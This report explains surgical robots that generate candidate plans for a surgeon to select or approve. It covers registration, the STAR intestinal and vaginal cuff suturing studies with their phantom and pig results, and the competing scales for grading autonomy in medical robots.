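# Surgical robots that propose plans for the surgeon to choose: autonomy levels, errors and oversight

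## What it means for a surgical robot to propose a plan

A surgical robot proposes a plan when its software works out one or more ways of doing a task, called candidate plans, shows them to the surgeon, and then carries out the one the surgeon accepts. Choosing between two or more candidates is called selection, and accepting or refusing a single one is called approval. Most robots that propose plans for soft-tissue surgery have so far done so only in animals and on phantoms (artificial models of tissue for testing), while some robots for bone, prostate biopsy and hair transplantation treat patients. The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, does not propose plans.

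### Teleoperation, and robots that move by themselves

The da Vinci is teleoperated, which means that every movement of the robot follows a movement of the surgeon's hands. The surgeon sits at a console in the operating room, looks at a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient, and moves a pair of hand controls. A cart beside the patient carries the hinged arms that hold the camera and the instruments. Software converts the motion the surgeon wants at the tip of the tool into speeds for all the joints of the arm (Yip and Das, 2017, *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*). It can also scale the motion down, so that a large movement of the hand makes a small one inside the body. But the instruments still stop when the surgeon's hands do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concludes in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device is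 "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control".

This is what robotic surgery usually means in a hospital. The manufacturer, Intuitive (2026), counted 12,094 da Vinci systems in place at the end of September 2026, and it reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025 in *New meta-analysis shows statistically significant improvements in patient outcomes*. Yip and Das describe the da Vinci as capable of autonomous motion, though it was not approved for this when they wrote. The newest model adds force feedback and far more computing power, but Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that the surgeon still controls both the camera and the instruments.

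Some robots for knee replacement work differently. They descend from ROBODOC, which *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* identifies as the first robot in orthopaedic surgery, in 1992. Its manufacturer later renamed it TSolution One. These robots are "active", meaning that once the surgeon starts them, the arm cuts the bone by itself. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, a clinical study of knee replacements in patients, describes the procedure. Before the operation, the surgeon chooses the size and position of the implant on a CT scan. In the operating room, the surgeon exposes the knee, fixes one tracker to the thigh bone and one to the shin bone, and matches the real knee to the scan. After checking the match, the team clamps the leg rigidly to the robot. The arm then mills the bone away while the surgeon watches, protects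 the soft tissue around the joint and makes sure bone fragments are removed.

### What a surgical plan contains

A robot that moves by itself needs a plan, a description of the task precise enough for a machine to carry out. The contents of the plan depend on the task.

For a row of stitches, the plan mainly specifies where and in what order the needle enters and leaves the tissue on each side of the wound, how far apart the stitches are, and how far they are from the wound's edge.

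For a knee replacement, the plan starts from the implant. On TSolution One's planning workstation, the surgeon sets the position and orientation of the implant parts relative to a 3D model of the patient's bones, according to Innolitics' copy of the system's FDA summary. This determines the cuts, since the robot has to remove whatever bone the implant will replace. Small errors in angle matter, and *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* counts a knee as an outlier if its alignment is 3° or more from the target.

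The plan for a needle is a line from an entry point to a target that avoids anything the needle must not touch. The NeuroMate, a robot for brain surgery, positions itself along such a line, which its software works out from CT or MRI images. In brachytherapy, where doctors place small radioactive seeds in or near a tumour, the plan must also include each seed's position and the total radiation dose the seeds will deliver.

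In the knee case, the surgeon decides where the implant goes, but Yip and Das report that the ROBODOC software generates the cutter's motions and the surgeon verifies them. Even a robot that follows a surgeon's plan therefore fills in some of the detail itself, so it makes sense to ask of any system which parts of the plan the surgeon decided.

### Registration

A plan made on a scan gives positions in the scan's coordinates. The robot's arm has its own coordinate system, and the patient on the table is not lying exactly as in the scanner. Registration is the alignment of the scan or plan with the patient's body as it lies there. For something rigid, such as a bone, registration consists of one rotation and one shift, so a point *x* in the scan lies at *Rx + t* in the robot's coordinates, where *R* is the rotation and *t* the shift. The robot needs both to locate a planned cut on the patient.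 Even with a good plan, a 2° error in *R* puts a point 10 cm from the centre of rotation about 3.5 mm from where it should be.

To find the rotation and shift, the system needs points it can locate both in the scan and on the patient. In the ROBODOC procedure that Yip and Das describe, the surgeon puts titanium pins into the leg before the CT scan to serve as these points. The NeuroMate can use markers on the patient's head, which it finds again during the operation by timing ultrasound signals. In trials, its tracking error stayed below 2 mm.

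Because bone is stiff, a correct rotation and shift exist for aligning a plan with it, but the system still has to find them. Yip and Das's 2017 claim that this stiffness lets a plan be registered "without fail and without loss of accuracy" therefore seems too strong. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, report that registration from images, without fixed markers, still commonly produces errors larger than clinicians can accept. They add that a human surgeon notices and compensates for a slight misalignment, whereas current robots typically execute the plan without any independent check of the registration.

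Soft tissue is harder still to align because it stretches, slides and swells. No single rotation and shift is enough, and an alignment that was right at the start of the operation can be wrong ten minutes later. The brain, for example, moves even when the skull is still. A robot working on soft tissue has to keep measuring during the operation and may need to make a new plan when the tissue or the situation changes, which is called replanning.

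A candidate plan that looks right to the surgeon on the screen may still be several millimetres off in the patient if the image is wrongly registered to the patient's body.

### Generate, select, execute, monitor

Engineers divide a task like this into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and executing it. The human, the machine, or both can perform each function. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical devices, uses these functions to describe degrees of autonomy in *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). The IEC also applies the scheme outside robotics, to the automated defibrillator.

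For example, a surgeon may have to close a straight cut in the stomach wall with a running suture, a single thread that passes through the tissue many times. With a da Vinci, the surgeon performs all four functions. The surgeon looks at the cut, thinks of ways to space the stitches, chooses one, and drives the needle, watching the tissue and thread throughout. An experienced surgeon may not notice that generating and selecting are separate steps, because only one spacing comes to mind.

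The surgeon can also mark where the stitches should go and start the robot, which then sews by itself. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) uses almost exactly this case as an example of a robot that is autonomous for one task, with the surgeon monitoring and intervening as needed. In practice the robot has to do some monitoring too, because it needs sensors to track the soft tissue as it sews.

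When a surgical robot generates plans as well as carrying them out, its software measures the cut and displays, for example, one row with many closely spaced stitches and another with fewer. The surgeon picks a row and the robot sews it, while both monitor the stitching.

If the machine also selects, the software scores the two rows by a criterion set by its designers, picks the better one and begins. The surgeon can still watch, and can interrupt the robot to correct it or continue by hand (a takeover), but has no say before the needle moves.

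This report covers systems in which the robot generates plans, the surgeon selects one, the robot executes it and both monitor the execution. These systems are at Level 3, conditional autonomy, on the six-level scale that Yang and colleagues proposed for medical robots. Level 3 also includes systems that propose a single plan for the surgeon to approve. The standard example is STAR, a robot that sutures intestine.

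The division is not clear-cut, especially for selection. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, apply the four functions to a proposed assistant for endoscopic surgery. The surgeon chooses between options for the task, but the system can make small choices within limits that humans have approved beforehand. Some delegation of this kind is probably unavoidable, because a surgeon who chooses a row of stitches has still not chosen the needle's angle for each stitch, and would gain little from being asked to.

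### Proposing, advising and acting

Software that only gives advice, usually called decision support, can look identical on the screen to a system that proposes plans. It might outline a blood vessel in the camera image, warn that an instrument is getting close to it, or suggest a path for a screw. In a system that proposes plans, the surgeon commands the robot to carry out a suggestion by accepting it. Cho and colleagues find that in bone and brain surgery, systems with AI components mostly keep recommendation and execution separate, so the surgeon has to turn the suggestion into a command for the robot. This takes extra work but gives the surgeon another chance to notice a mistake.

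A robot that follows a surgeon's plan differs from one that proposes a plan because the surgeon makes the important decisions, then watches as the robot moves by itself. The FDA's *Indications for Use* for TSolution One describes software that assists the physician with planning and a tool that carries out the plan "under the direction of the surgeon".

The CyberKnife, a robot that treats tumours with beams of radiation, is closer to the systems described here. Yip and Das describe how a surgeon outlines the regions of interest on a scan, the planning software computes how to aim the beams to maximise the dose to the tumour, and the surgeon adjusts and approves the plan before treatment. But no instrument touches the patient, and the surgeon can work on the plan beforehand, when the patient has no open wound.

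Other robots choose their own next step. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built one, SRT-H, which learned from videos of surgeons. Nordqvist reports that it successfully carried out a sequence of 17 tasks in gallbladder removal, including placing clips and cutting, on all eight gallbladders tested. The gallbladders were outside any living body, so there was no circulation to cause bleeding and no breathing to move the tissue. Even so, the result means we can't assume that a surgeon selects the plan because the robot couldn't continue otherwise.

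### Why build such a system, and why worry about it

One reason is consistency. People get tired and their hands shake, and Yip and Das argue that this makes fine work vary between experts and novices and between large cities and remote places. A robot repeats a motion as accurately at the end of the day as at the start. But this is mostly an argument for letting the robot carry out the surgery. In the same chapter, Yip and Das judged planning before the operation to be better suited to human surgeons, because robots lacked judgement. One answer to that worry is to have the software measure, calculate and generate plans, and have the surgeon use judgement to choose among them. It is less clear whether surgeons really exercise that judgement when they are given ready-made options.

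Access to surgery is another reason. *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* cites a forecast that knee replacements in the United States will rise from 631,000 in 2012 to 1,532,000 in 2050, and *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) predicts that the number of surgeons will grow too slowly to meet the need for surgery. A robot that must wait for a surgeon's choice still needs a surgeon, so it improves access only if it shortens operations or helps less experienced surgeons do well. The knee study suggests that it may help less experienced surgeons, since those using a robot have matched the accuracy of more experienced ones.

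Developers also hope to reduce the surgeon's workload. Wang and colleagues expect their proposed assistant to lower mental strain by working out the detailed motions from a short instruction, but they did not measure workload. The surgeon may also trade one kind of strain for another, since comparing plans and supervising a moving robot take effort too.

Robots that both plan and operate raise a safety concern because the surgeon loses two ways of preventing mistakes. In teleoperation, the surgeon makes every movement and can stop partway through. A surgeon who drew up the plan for a milling robot no longer makes the movements, but knows what the plan was meant to achieve and which alternatives it ruled out. When the robot draws up the plan and carries it out, the surgeon has neither advantage and has to find any mistake by inspection. If most proposals are good, the surgeon may develop automation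 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Missed mistakes can be serious because much of surgery, such as removing bone, cannot be undone. Cho and colleagues note that humans remain legally and ethically responsible for the outcome however much of the work the machine does, and that researchers have put far more effort into making these robots autonomous than into finding out how a surgeon can check them.

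## A full example: the robot that offers two ways to sew an intestine

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of small intestine back together, a join called an anastomosis. If the join leaks, bowel contents escape into the abdomen, so the stitches have to be close, even and deep enough. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested a version of STAR on phantoms and in live pigs, but not in patients. This version works through small openings in the abdomen and offers two candidate plans before it sews.

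STAR has two robot arms. One carries the cameras, and the other carries a suturing tool with a jaw that fits over the edge of the tissue and a needle that passes through it. People still do much of the operation. In the pig experiments, a surgeon found a loop of bowel, cut it, and hung the two open ends from the abdominal wall with temporary stitches. The team then put fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue, and an assistant stood by to clear loose thread. The whole procedure took about four hours, including about one hour of sewing.

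### From markers to two candidate plans

Planning begins when the person at the screen, whom Saeidi and colleagues call the operator, gives a command. The markers glow in near-infrared light, so a camera can follow them through blood and thin layers of tissue. A neural network uses their movement over the previous two seconds to classify the bowel as moving with the breath or standing still. The team trained the network on 9,294 labelled examples from pig operations. It correctly detected changes between the two states in 91.52% of 165 tests on synthetic tissue and in 90% of 60 samples from live pigs.

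STAR has to wait for the pause because movement blurs its measurement of the tissue. A projector casts striped patterns onto the bowel, and software uses the camera's picture of them to reconstruct the surface as a point cloud, a set of points in space that traces the bowel's shape.

The planner finds the markers on the point cloud and uses them as the ends of each row of stitches. It then produces two candidate plans, each a list of stitch positions. The first places a stitch every 3 mm between the markers, a distance the team chose based on earlier work on how spacing, tissue thickness and stitch depth affect leaks. The second uses the same spacing but adds extra stitches in the corners, where the shape of the bowel makes a tight seal harder to get.

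The software then filters noise out of the plans and predicts whether the tool will fit. At each planned stitch, it lays a box the size of the tool over the point cloud. It counts the tissue points that would sit properly inside the jaw and the points that the tool would hit. If the second count is more than 80% of the first, the software treats the stitch as risky.

Saeidi and colleagues give two accounts of what happens next. In their overview, the system discards unusable plans and generates new ones until it has a usable set. In their detailed description, the system warns the operator that the tool may collide or misplace a stitch, and the operator can ask for another plan. Each account probably applies to a different fault, since the detailed description also says the software makes a new plan by itself when the image is noisy. If the system discards unusable plans before the operator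 sees them, the operator only has to judge the remaining ones, but an operator who gets a warning has to decide how seriously to take it.

### One choice, then one stitch at a time

The operator now selects a plan, deciding only whether the corners need extra stitches. Both plans come from the same markers and the same point cloud, so if the planner has put a marker in the wrong place, both are wrong in the same way and comparing them won't reveal the error. The operator also supervises from a flat camera picture, although the planner works in three dimensions. Saeidi and colleagues considered the flat picture sufficient for supervision, but they did not compare it with a 3D one.

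After the selection, the camera backs away to make room for the suturing tool, and the robot begins the first stitch. It has to reach the bowel during a pause in breathing, so the software calculates when the tool should start moving:

*t* = *nT* − *d/v*

Here *T* is the length of one breath, *d* the distance to the stitch, *v* the average speed of the tool, and *n* the number of the first breath that still leaves enough time. At 14 breaths a minute, a breath lasts about 4.3 seconds. A tool that is 20 mm away and moves at 10 mm per second starts two seconds before the pause. The needle fires at the end of the next breath. It takes half a second to pass through the tissue, while the bowel stays still for a little over one second. The assistant then clears the loose thread, and the robot pulls the stitch tight.

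After every stitch, the camera takes a new picture of the markers, and the software compares it with the picture from the start of the current plan. If any marker has moved more than 3 mm, the software recommends a new plan, and the operator restarts the planning and approves the result. Otherwise, the software tells the operator that the old plan is still usable. The limit is 3 mm because a larger shift is over half the size of the tool's jaw, so stitches sewn at the old positions would be misplaced.

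The software compares against the start of the plan, so it also catches slow drift. Three shifts of 1.5 mm in the same direction add up to 4.5 mm and trigger the rule, though none would alone. But the software only measures the markers, so the rule does not respond if the bowel bulges between two markers that stay put. An earlier planner from the same group, described by Kam, Saeidi and colleagues (2019) in *Semi-autonomous Robotic Anastomoses of Vaginal Cuffs Using Marker Enhanced 3D Imaging*, instead updated the rest of the plan after every stitch on synthetic tissue.

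Sometimes a stitch lands in the wrong place or catches only one of the two layers of bowel. STAR has no sensor in the jaw to detect this, so the operator has to notice it. The operator then takes over, adjusts the tool's position on the screen, repeats the stitch and lets the robot continue.

### Results on phantoms

For the main comparison, STAR sewed five samples of synthetic bowel. Four surgeons from two Washington hospitals each sewed one sample with ordinary laparoscopic instruments and one with a teleoperated da Vinci robot. A moving platform simulated breathing, and the team deformed the tissue three times during each test by loosening and tightening the threads that held it.

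| | STAR | Manual laparoscopy | Teleoperated da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 111 | 139 |
| Corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average spacing | 3.05 mm | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm |
| Variation in spacing (standard deviation as a share of the average) | 26.36% | 45.37% | 41.42% |
| Variation in stitch depth (same measure) | 29.99% | 54.41% | 32.57% |
| Average time | 55.41 min | 51.08 min | 31.96 min |

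STAR placed 83.05% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. The operator had to correct the other 20, 12 of them in the corners, by an average of 3.1 mm and at most 6 mm. Without the operator, about one stitch in six would have stayed wrong. For the surgeons, a correction meant putting the needle into the tissue and pulling it straight out again. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the surgeons were correcting their own stitches, while STAR needed a human to take over.

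Saeidi and colleagues attribute the 20 corrections to small planning errors, tool-positioning errors, corners that were hard to reach, and stitches that were too shallow. The planning errors were in plans that had passed the software's checks and that the operator had approved, and they appeared only when the tool reached the tissue. This suggests that the operator, while watching the robot work, caught errors they had missed when choosing a plan. Saeidi and colleagues don't break the 20 down by cause, so we don't know how many faulty positions the operator approved.

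STAR spaced its stitches clearly more evenly than the surgeons did. Its stitches were also more even in depth than those made by hand, but the difference from the da Vinci was not statistically significant. The very small error probabilities that Saeidi and colleagues report call for caution because they treat every stitch as a separate observation, though all the surgeons' stitches came from the same four people. The surgeons also had no 3 mm target. The team asked them to sew as they would in a patient, and with the da Vinci they put their stitches about half as far apart as STAR did. A close, slightly uneven row may seal as well as a wide, even one. The team did not measure leak pressure on the phantoms, though in scans of one example from each group, fluid flowed most smoothly through STAR's join.

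The da Vinci was much faster than STAR, with a gap of 23 minutes per sample. Replanning and supervision, which includes approving plans and correcting positions, accounted for 19.66 minutes of that gap because teleoperation did not need them. However, STAR's times were much more predictable than those of manual surgery, with a standard deviation of about 3 minutes compared with 33.

### Results in live pigs

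Before using STAR on live animals, the team reduced the number of plan options and replanning steps, lowered the speed limits, and added human checks. The operator had to fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve every firing of the needle. Saeidi and colleagues do not say how many plan options remained, but the phantom version had only two, so the operator in the pig experiment was probably approving a single plan. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about choosing between plans. Having a single plan would not by itself take STAR out of Level 3, though its level is disputed. The team's early draft, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (2021), claimed Level 3, but the published abstract omits that label.

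STAR operated on four pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand as a control. After a week, the team removed the healed section of bowel and raised the pressure inside it. They stopped at 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi) to keep the tissue intact for examination under a microscope. A value of 1.2 therefore means the join reached the limit of the test.

| Animal | Stitches | Stitches corrected | Time | Width of the opening (share of normal) | Leak pressure |
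|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 24 | 4 | 59.71 min | 85% | 0.23 psi |
| STAR, pig 2 | 17 | 7 | 55.64 min | 85% | 0.12 psi |
| STAR, pig 3 | 24 | 11 | 65.73 min | 90% | 1.2 psi |
| STAR, pig 4 | 21 | 7 | 67.03 min | 95% | 1.2 psi |
| Control, by hand | 21 | 9 | 25.6 min | 90% | 1.2 psi |

Two of STAR's four joins held as much pressure as the test allowed. The other two gave way at about a fifth and a tenth of what the control withstood. Saeidi and colleagues report the average, 0.69 psi, and conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. De Momi and Segato repeat that conclusion in their commentary, *Autonomous robotic surgery makes light work of anastomosis*, but mention that there was only one control animal. In STAR's favour, Saeidi and colleagues found scar tissue and adhesions like those in the control animal, and saw no difference in healing or inflammation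 under the microscope. But the individual pressures make their conclusion hard to accept, because the average combines two failures with two capped values and describes none of the four pigs.

STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, well below its result on phantoms. The surgeon placed 57.14% correctly in the control pig, but one animal is too few to establish a difference that small. Saeidi and colleagues list several reasons why living animals were harder than phantoms. The pigs differed in size, which affected where the instruments could enter and what they could reach. The skin gave way under the threads that held the bowel, gas leaked from the abdomen, and swollen tissue did not always fit in the tool's jaw. The tool's shaft also bent where it passed through the abdominal wall. None of these problems would appear in a list of stitch positions, so an operator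 could not have found them by studying the plan.

The share of stitches that were right first time also seems a poor guide to how sound the join is. Pig 1 needed the fewest corrections, but its join leaked early, while pig 3 needed the most and its join reached the limit. Four animals are too few to establish what caused the weak joins, but they are enough to show that the share of stitches right first time can't replace a direct measure of the join's soundness.

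The robot took about 62 minutes on average to sew the intestine, compared with 25.6 for the surgeon. Planning took 8.5 of those 62 minutes, with an average of three plans per animal, and supervision took 10.2. Much of the remaining time was due to the robot's low speed limits.

Later descriptions sometimes merge the two experiments. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of its kind and credits it with more consistent spacing and depth than expert surgeons in four pigs. Those measurements were made in the phantoms, not the pigs. After a week of healing, the team could no longer measure spacing and depth in the pigs. It also had no da Vinci for comparison, because the hospital allowed its machine to operate only on human patients.

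### How much the choice contributed

Neither experiment measured how well the operator chose, and nobody deliberately included a faulty plan among the candidates to see whether the operator would reject it. Saeidi and colleagues also do not report how often the operator picked the extra corner stitches, or whether those stitches helped. Their effect would have been worth studying, since 12 of the 20 corrections on phantoms and 14 of the 29 in pigs were in the corners.

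The team also did not separate the effect of choosing a plan from the effect of precise execution. STAR may have sewn more evenly than the surgeons because of the planner, the operator's selection, or the precision of its motorised tool. The team did not test the same robot sewing plans that nobody had selected, or surgeons sewing by hand along a row of marked points. Telling the three causes apart would have required the first comparison and perhaps the second.

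The group's earlier robot gave the operator nothing to choose. In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, Shademan, Decker and colleagues (2016) tested a version of STAR for open surgery, in which the bowel lay outside the body and a fixture held it still. The software calculated one row of stitches, and the operator monitored each step. On pig tissue and in living pigs, the researchers found that STAR's results were better than those of expert surgeons working by hand or with a teleoperated robot. Bowel sewn by STAR withstood nearly twice as much pressure before leaking as bowel sewn by hand, according to Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*. Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) quotes the researchers as saying that misplaced needles were about equally common with every method.

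So STAR already had an advantage when it offered a single plan. The second plan can't have caused that advantage, though it may have improved the 2022 version.

The 2016 robot needed a lot of help. Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports that the researchers intervened in about 40% of trials, in one case by holding the thread. Saeidi and colleagues later reported that 57.8% of its stitches needed no adjustment, compared with 83% for the new version. That comparison favors the new version, because the 83% comes from tests on phantoms. In live pigs the new version reached 66.28%, although working inside a breathing abdomen was also harder. For the new version, the team added breathing detection, noise filtering, collision prediction, suggestions to replan and the second plan. We can't tell from the data which of these changes produced the improvement.

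Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington who was not part of the team, objected in Strickland's article that humans had placed the markers the robot relied on, and that surgeons often join bowel with a stapler, which takes seconds. Both objections still apply to the 2022 version. Observador's *Estudo. Robô realiza a primeira cirurgia realista sem ajuda humana* (2025) reports that Axel Krieger, who led the 2022 work, has since contrasted STAR with the group's newer SRT-H, comparing STAR to a robot that learned to drive one carefully mapped route.

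The 2022 study included a first attempt to work without markers. A neural network located the four corners of a piece of synthetic bowel with an average error of 2.6 pixels, when about 11 pixels would have been acceptable. The test was easy, though, because the team trained the network on 25 frames of a 45-second video and tested it on 25 other frames from the same video.

### A later version with one plan and many approvals

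In the group's next suturing study, STAR worked without markers but no longer offered a choice of plans. Kam, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking*, used STAR on synthetic tissue to close the top of the vagina, as surgeons do after removing the uterus. The software produces one optimised plan, and for each stitch a human approves the approach, the firing of the needle and the tightening of the thread.

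The main advance is in the planner. The 2022 planner worked out where each stitch should go but did not adapt the angle of the tool to the tissue. The new one tries out a range of small shifts and rotations at every stitch and gives each a score. While the wound is open, the score is

*J* = *W*<sub>jaw</sub> − *W*<sub>left</sub> − *W*<sub>right</sub>

The first term adds up the tissue points that would lie inside the jaw, weighted by position. The other two terms do the same for points that would hit the tool on either side of the jaw. The software keeps the pose with the highest score. If a planned stitch lies less than 5 mm from the straight line between the two ends of the wound, the software treats the wound as closed at that point. It then ignores contact on one side of the jaw and multiplies the penalty for contact on the other side by five.

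The 2022 version used the same information to warn the operator of collisions that might make a stitch fail. This version looks for a better angle first, so the operator has less to sort out.

The new planner brought the tool to the right place at 35 of 36 planned positions (97%), compared with 66% for an older planner. In four complete closures, 97.7% of the stitches needed no manual repositioning. The figure was 75% in the group's previous vaginal cuff study, which used a system that estimated its chance of success at each stitch and suggested manual help when needed. The one stitch that needed correction in 2023 was at a folded edge, where the needle could not have gone in properly without a human moving the tool. STAR's stitch spacing was 1.81 times as consistent as that of an experienced surgeon using a da Vinci.

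These are the best first-attempt figures for any version of STAR, and this version offers no alternative plans. Its improvement over the older planner on the same kind of tissue suggests that better planning increases stitch accuracy more than offering a second option does, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

The figures do not apply to intestine. The synthetic tissue was held still in a ring and was 5 mm thick, while small bowel is less than 2 mm thick. Kam and colleagues calculate that their camera would capture about 60% fewer points along the bowel's edge, perhaps too few for the planner to work well. They suggest placing the camera closer or using the striped-light method from the intestinal version.

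The replanning rule is also looser than the one in the 2022 version. It triggers a new plan when the landmarks have moved more than 5 mm on average since the previous reading. One landmark can therefore move a long way without triggering a new plan if the others stay still, and a steady drift of 4 mm per stitch would never trigger one. This hardly matters when a ring holds the tissue in place, but in a breathing animal the human who approves each stitch would have to notice the movement.

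## How autonomy is graded in medical robotics

Engineers and surgeons use several scales to grade autonomy, so "Level 3" means little without the name of the scale. For example, STAR once offered the surgeon two plans and later offered only one. This change does not affect its level on the scale that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017, but on a newer scale with the same level numbers and nearly the same level names, a robot that offers one plan can rank above a robot that offers two.

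### Six levels, modelled on cars

In a two-page editorial, Yang and colleagues pointed out that medical robots had no official levels of automation like those that already existed for road vehicles. They proposed six levels as one possible framework, mainly to start a discussion.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example in the editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Teleoperated robots, including those that scale motion down |
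| 1 | Robot assistance | The human steers continuously while the robot guides or helps | A robot with "virtual fixtures", software limits on where the tool can go |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The human starts a task and the robot does it | Sewing where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the human selects or approves | A powered artificial leg that senses when its wearer wants to move |
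| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident", like a surgeon in training |
| 5 | Full autonomy | No human needed | A robotic surgeon, which the editorial calls science fiction |

At Level 1, the surgeon steers the robot. At Level 2, the surgeon only starts, watches and interrupts it. At Level 3, the robot also takes over working out how to do the task. According to the editorial, a Level 3 system "generates task strategies but relies on the human to select from among different strategies ...", which includes robots that offer a single plan.

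The editorial adds that a Level 3 surgical robot can do a task without close oversight. This is separate from the requirement that the operator select or approve a strategy, and a robot can meet only one of the two. In tests on phantoms, STAR's operator selected a plan but still had to watch the robot closely. The editorial's own example of Level 3, an artificial leg, adjusts without its wearer's direct attention, but nobody selects or approves a strategy. Most later writers have taken the sentence about selecting and approving as the definition, and this report does the same.

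### Other scales with the same numbers

Three later scales keep the numbering from 0 to 5 but define the levels differently. Haidegger (2019), in *Autonomy for Surgical Robots*, ranks robots mainly by how much of an operation they can do. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), put more emphasis on planning, calling a machine automatic if it behaves predictably and can make only small adjustments, and autonomous if it can make a new plan to cope with a large change. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, combined earlier scales and added comments from surgeons to specify more exactly what the surgeon does at each level.

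| Scale | Teleoperated robot | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Level 0 | Generates strategies; a human selects one, or approves the one the robot has chosen | Makes medical decisions under supervision |
| Haidegger | Level 1 | Does large parts of an operation and makes minor decisions, under supervision | Does a whole operation from a plan that a human has approved; the human can only stop it |
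| Attanasio and colleagues | Level 0 | Plans a task and updates the plan while carrying it out | Plans and carries out a series of tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | Level 1 | Proposes various strategies that the surgeon may select from or revise | Selects the best plan itself and carries it out once the surgeon approves |

Yang and colleagues place human approval of a single plan at Level 3, while Haidegger and Lee and colleagues place it at Level 4. Attanasio and colleagues don't include this approval in their definition of either level. A robot could therefore reach their Level 3 by changing its plan during a task without approval, which would look more like Level 4 on Yang's scale.

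Some scales have no separate level for robots that propose plans. Yip and Das use four levels: direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Under supervised autonomy, the human gives high-level commands and the robot works out the motions. A robot that follows the surgeon's plan and a robot that offers its own would both belong there, although the surgeon does quite different work in each case.

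Other researchers have built scales for a single kind of procedure. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) covers robots that steer instruments through blood vessels and other passages in the body. It divides the task into finding the target, planning the route, and following the route with replanning, and assigns each part to a human or a machine. This makes it clearer what counts as a plan, but the resulting level can't be compared with that of a robot that cuts bone.

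### Scoring the four functions

The IEC proposed a "degree of autonomy" rather than levels of this kind. Its working group first hoped to use autonomy to tell medical robots from other devices, but realised that ordinary devices already had some. It therefore settled on a concept that applies to any electrical medical device, and described it through four functions: generating, selecting, executing and monitoring. The IEC scheme adapts a classification by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had studied how people perform when they share control with a machine. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, present the six levels as a simplification of the IEC scheme.

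The IEC gives three example methods for determining the degree of autonomy: descriptive, binary and weighted. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, points out that the IEC gives no way to convert one method's result into another's. Chinzei led the group that wrote the first safety standard for surgical robots, which sets no requirements specific to autonomy.

In the version of STAR that sewed phantoms, for example, the machine generates the plans, the human selects one, the machine executes it, and both monitor the process.

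A binary score assigns each function to either the machine (1) or the human (0). In STAR, generating and executing score 1 each, and selecting scores 0. Monitoring is shared, because the software checks for tissue movement and the operator watches for bad stitches. STAR therefore scores 2 or 3 out of 4, depending on which kind of monitoring the scorer considers more important.

A weighted score allows values in between. Jianu (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions*, describes the degree of autonomy as a normalised sum of the four functions, each running from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully autonomous). With equal weights, this gives

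*D* = (*G* + *S* + *E* + *M*) / 4

where *G*, *S*, *E* and *M* are the machine's shares of generating, selecting, executing and monitoring. The values below are illustrative, not the IEC's own. They count shared monitoring as 0.5, and also count selection as 0.5 when the machine picks a plan and the human can refuse it.

| Robot | *G* | *S* | *E* | *M* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
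| Sews where the surgeon has marked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Offers two plans (STAR on phantoms) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Offers one plan for approval | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Picks a plan and starts by itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The order is sensible, and the score separates selection from approval, which Yang's Level 3 does not. But the scores are less exact than they look. Giving selection half the weight and each other function a sixth lowers STAR's score from 0.625 to about 0.42, with no change to the robot. One could also argue that STAR's share of execution was 0.83, since the operator had to correct 17% of its stitches.

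Averaging the functions also hides which ones the machine performs. Software that generates plans and picks the best, but leaves the cutting and monitoring to the surgeon, scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. A robot that cuts and monitors, following a plan the surgeon drew up and chose, also scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The software could give bad advice and the robot could cut in the wrong place, so a surgeon would need different skills to supervise them.

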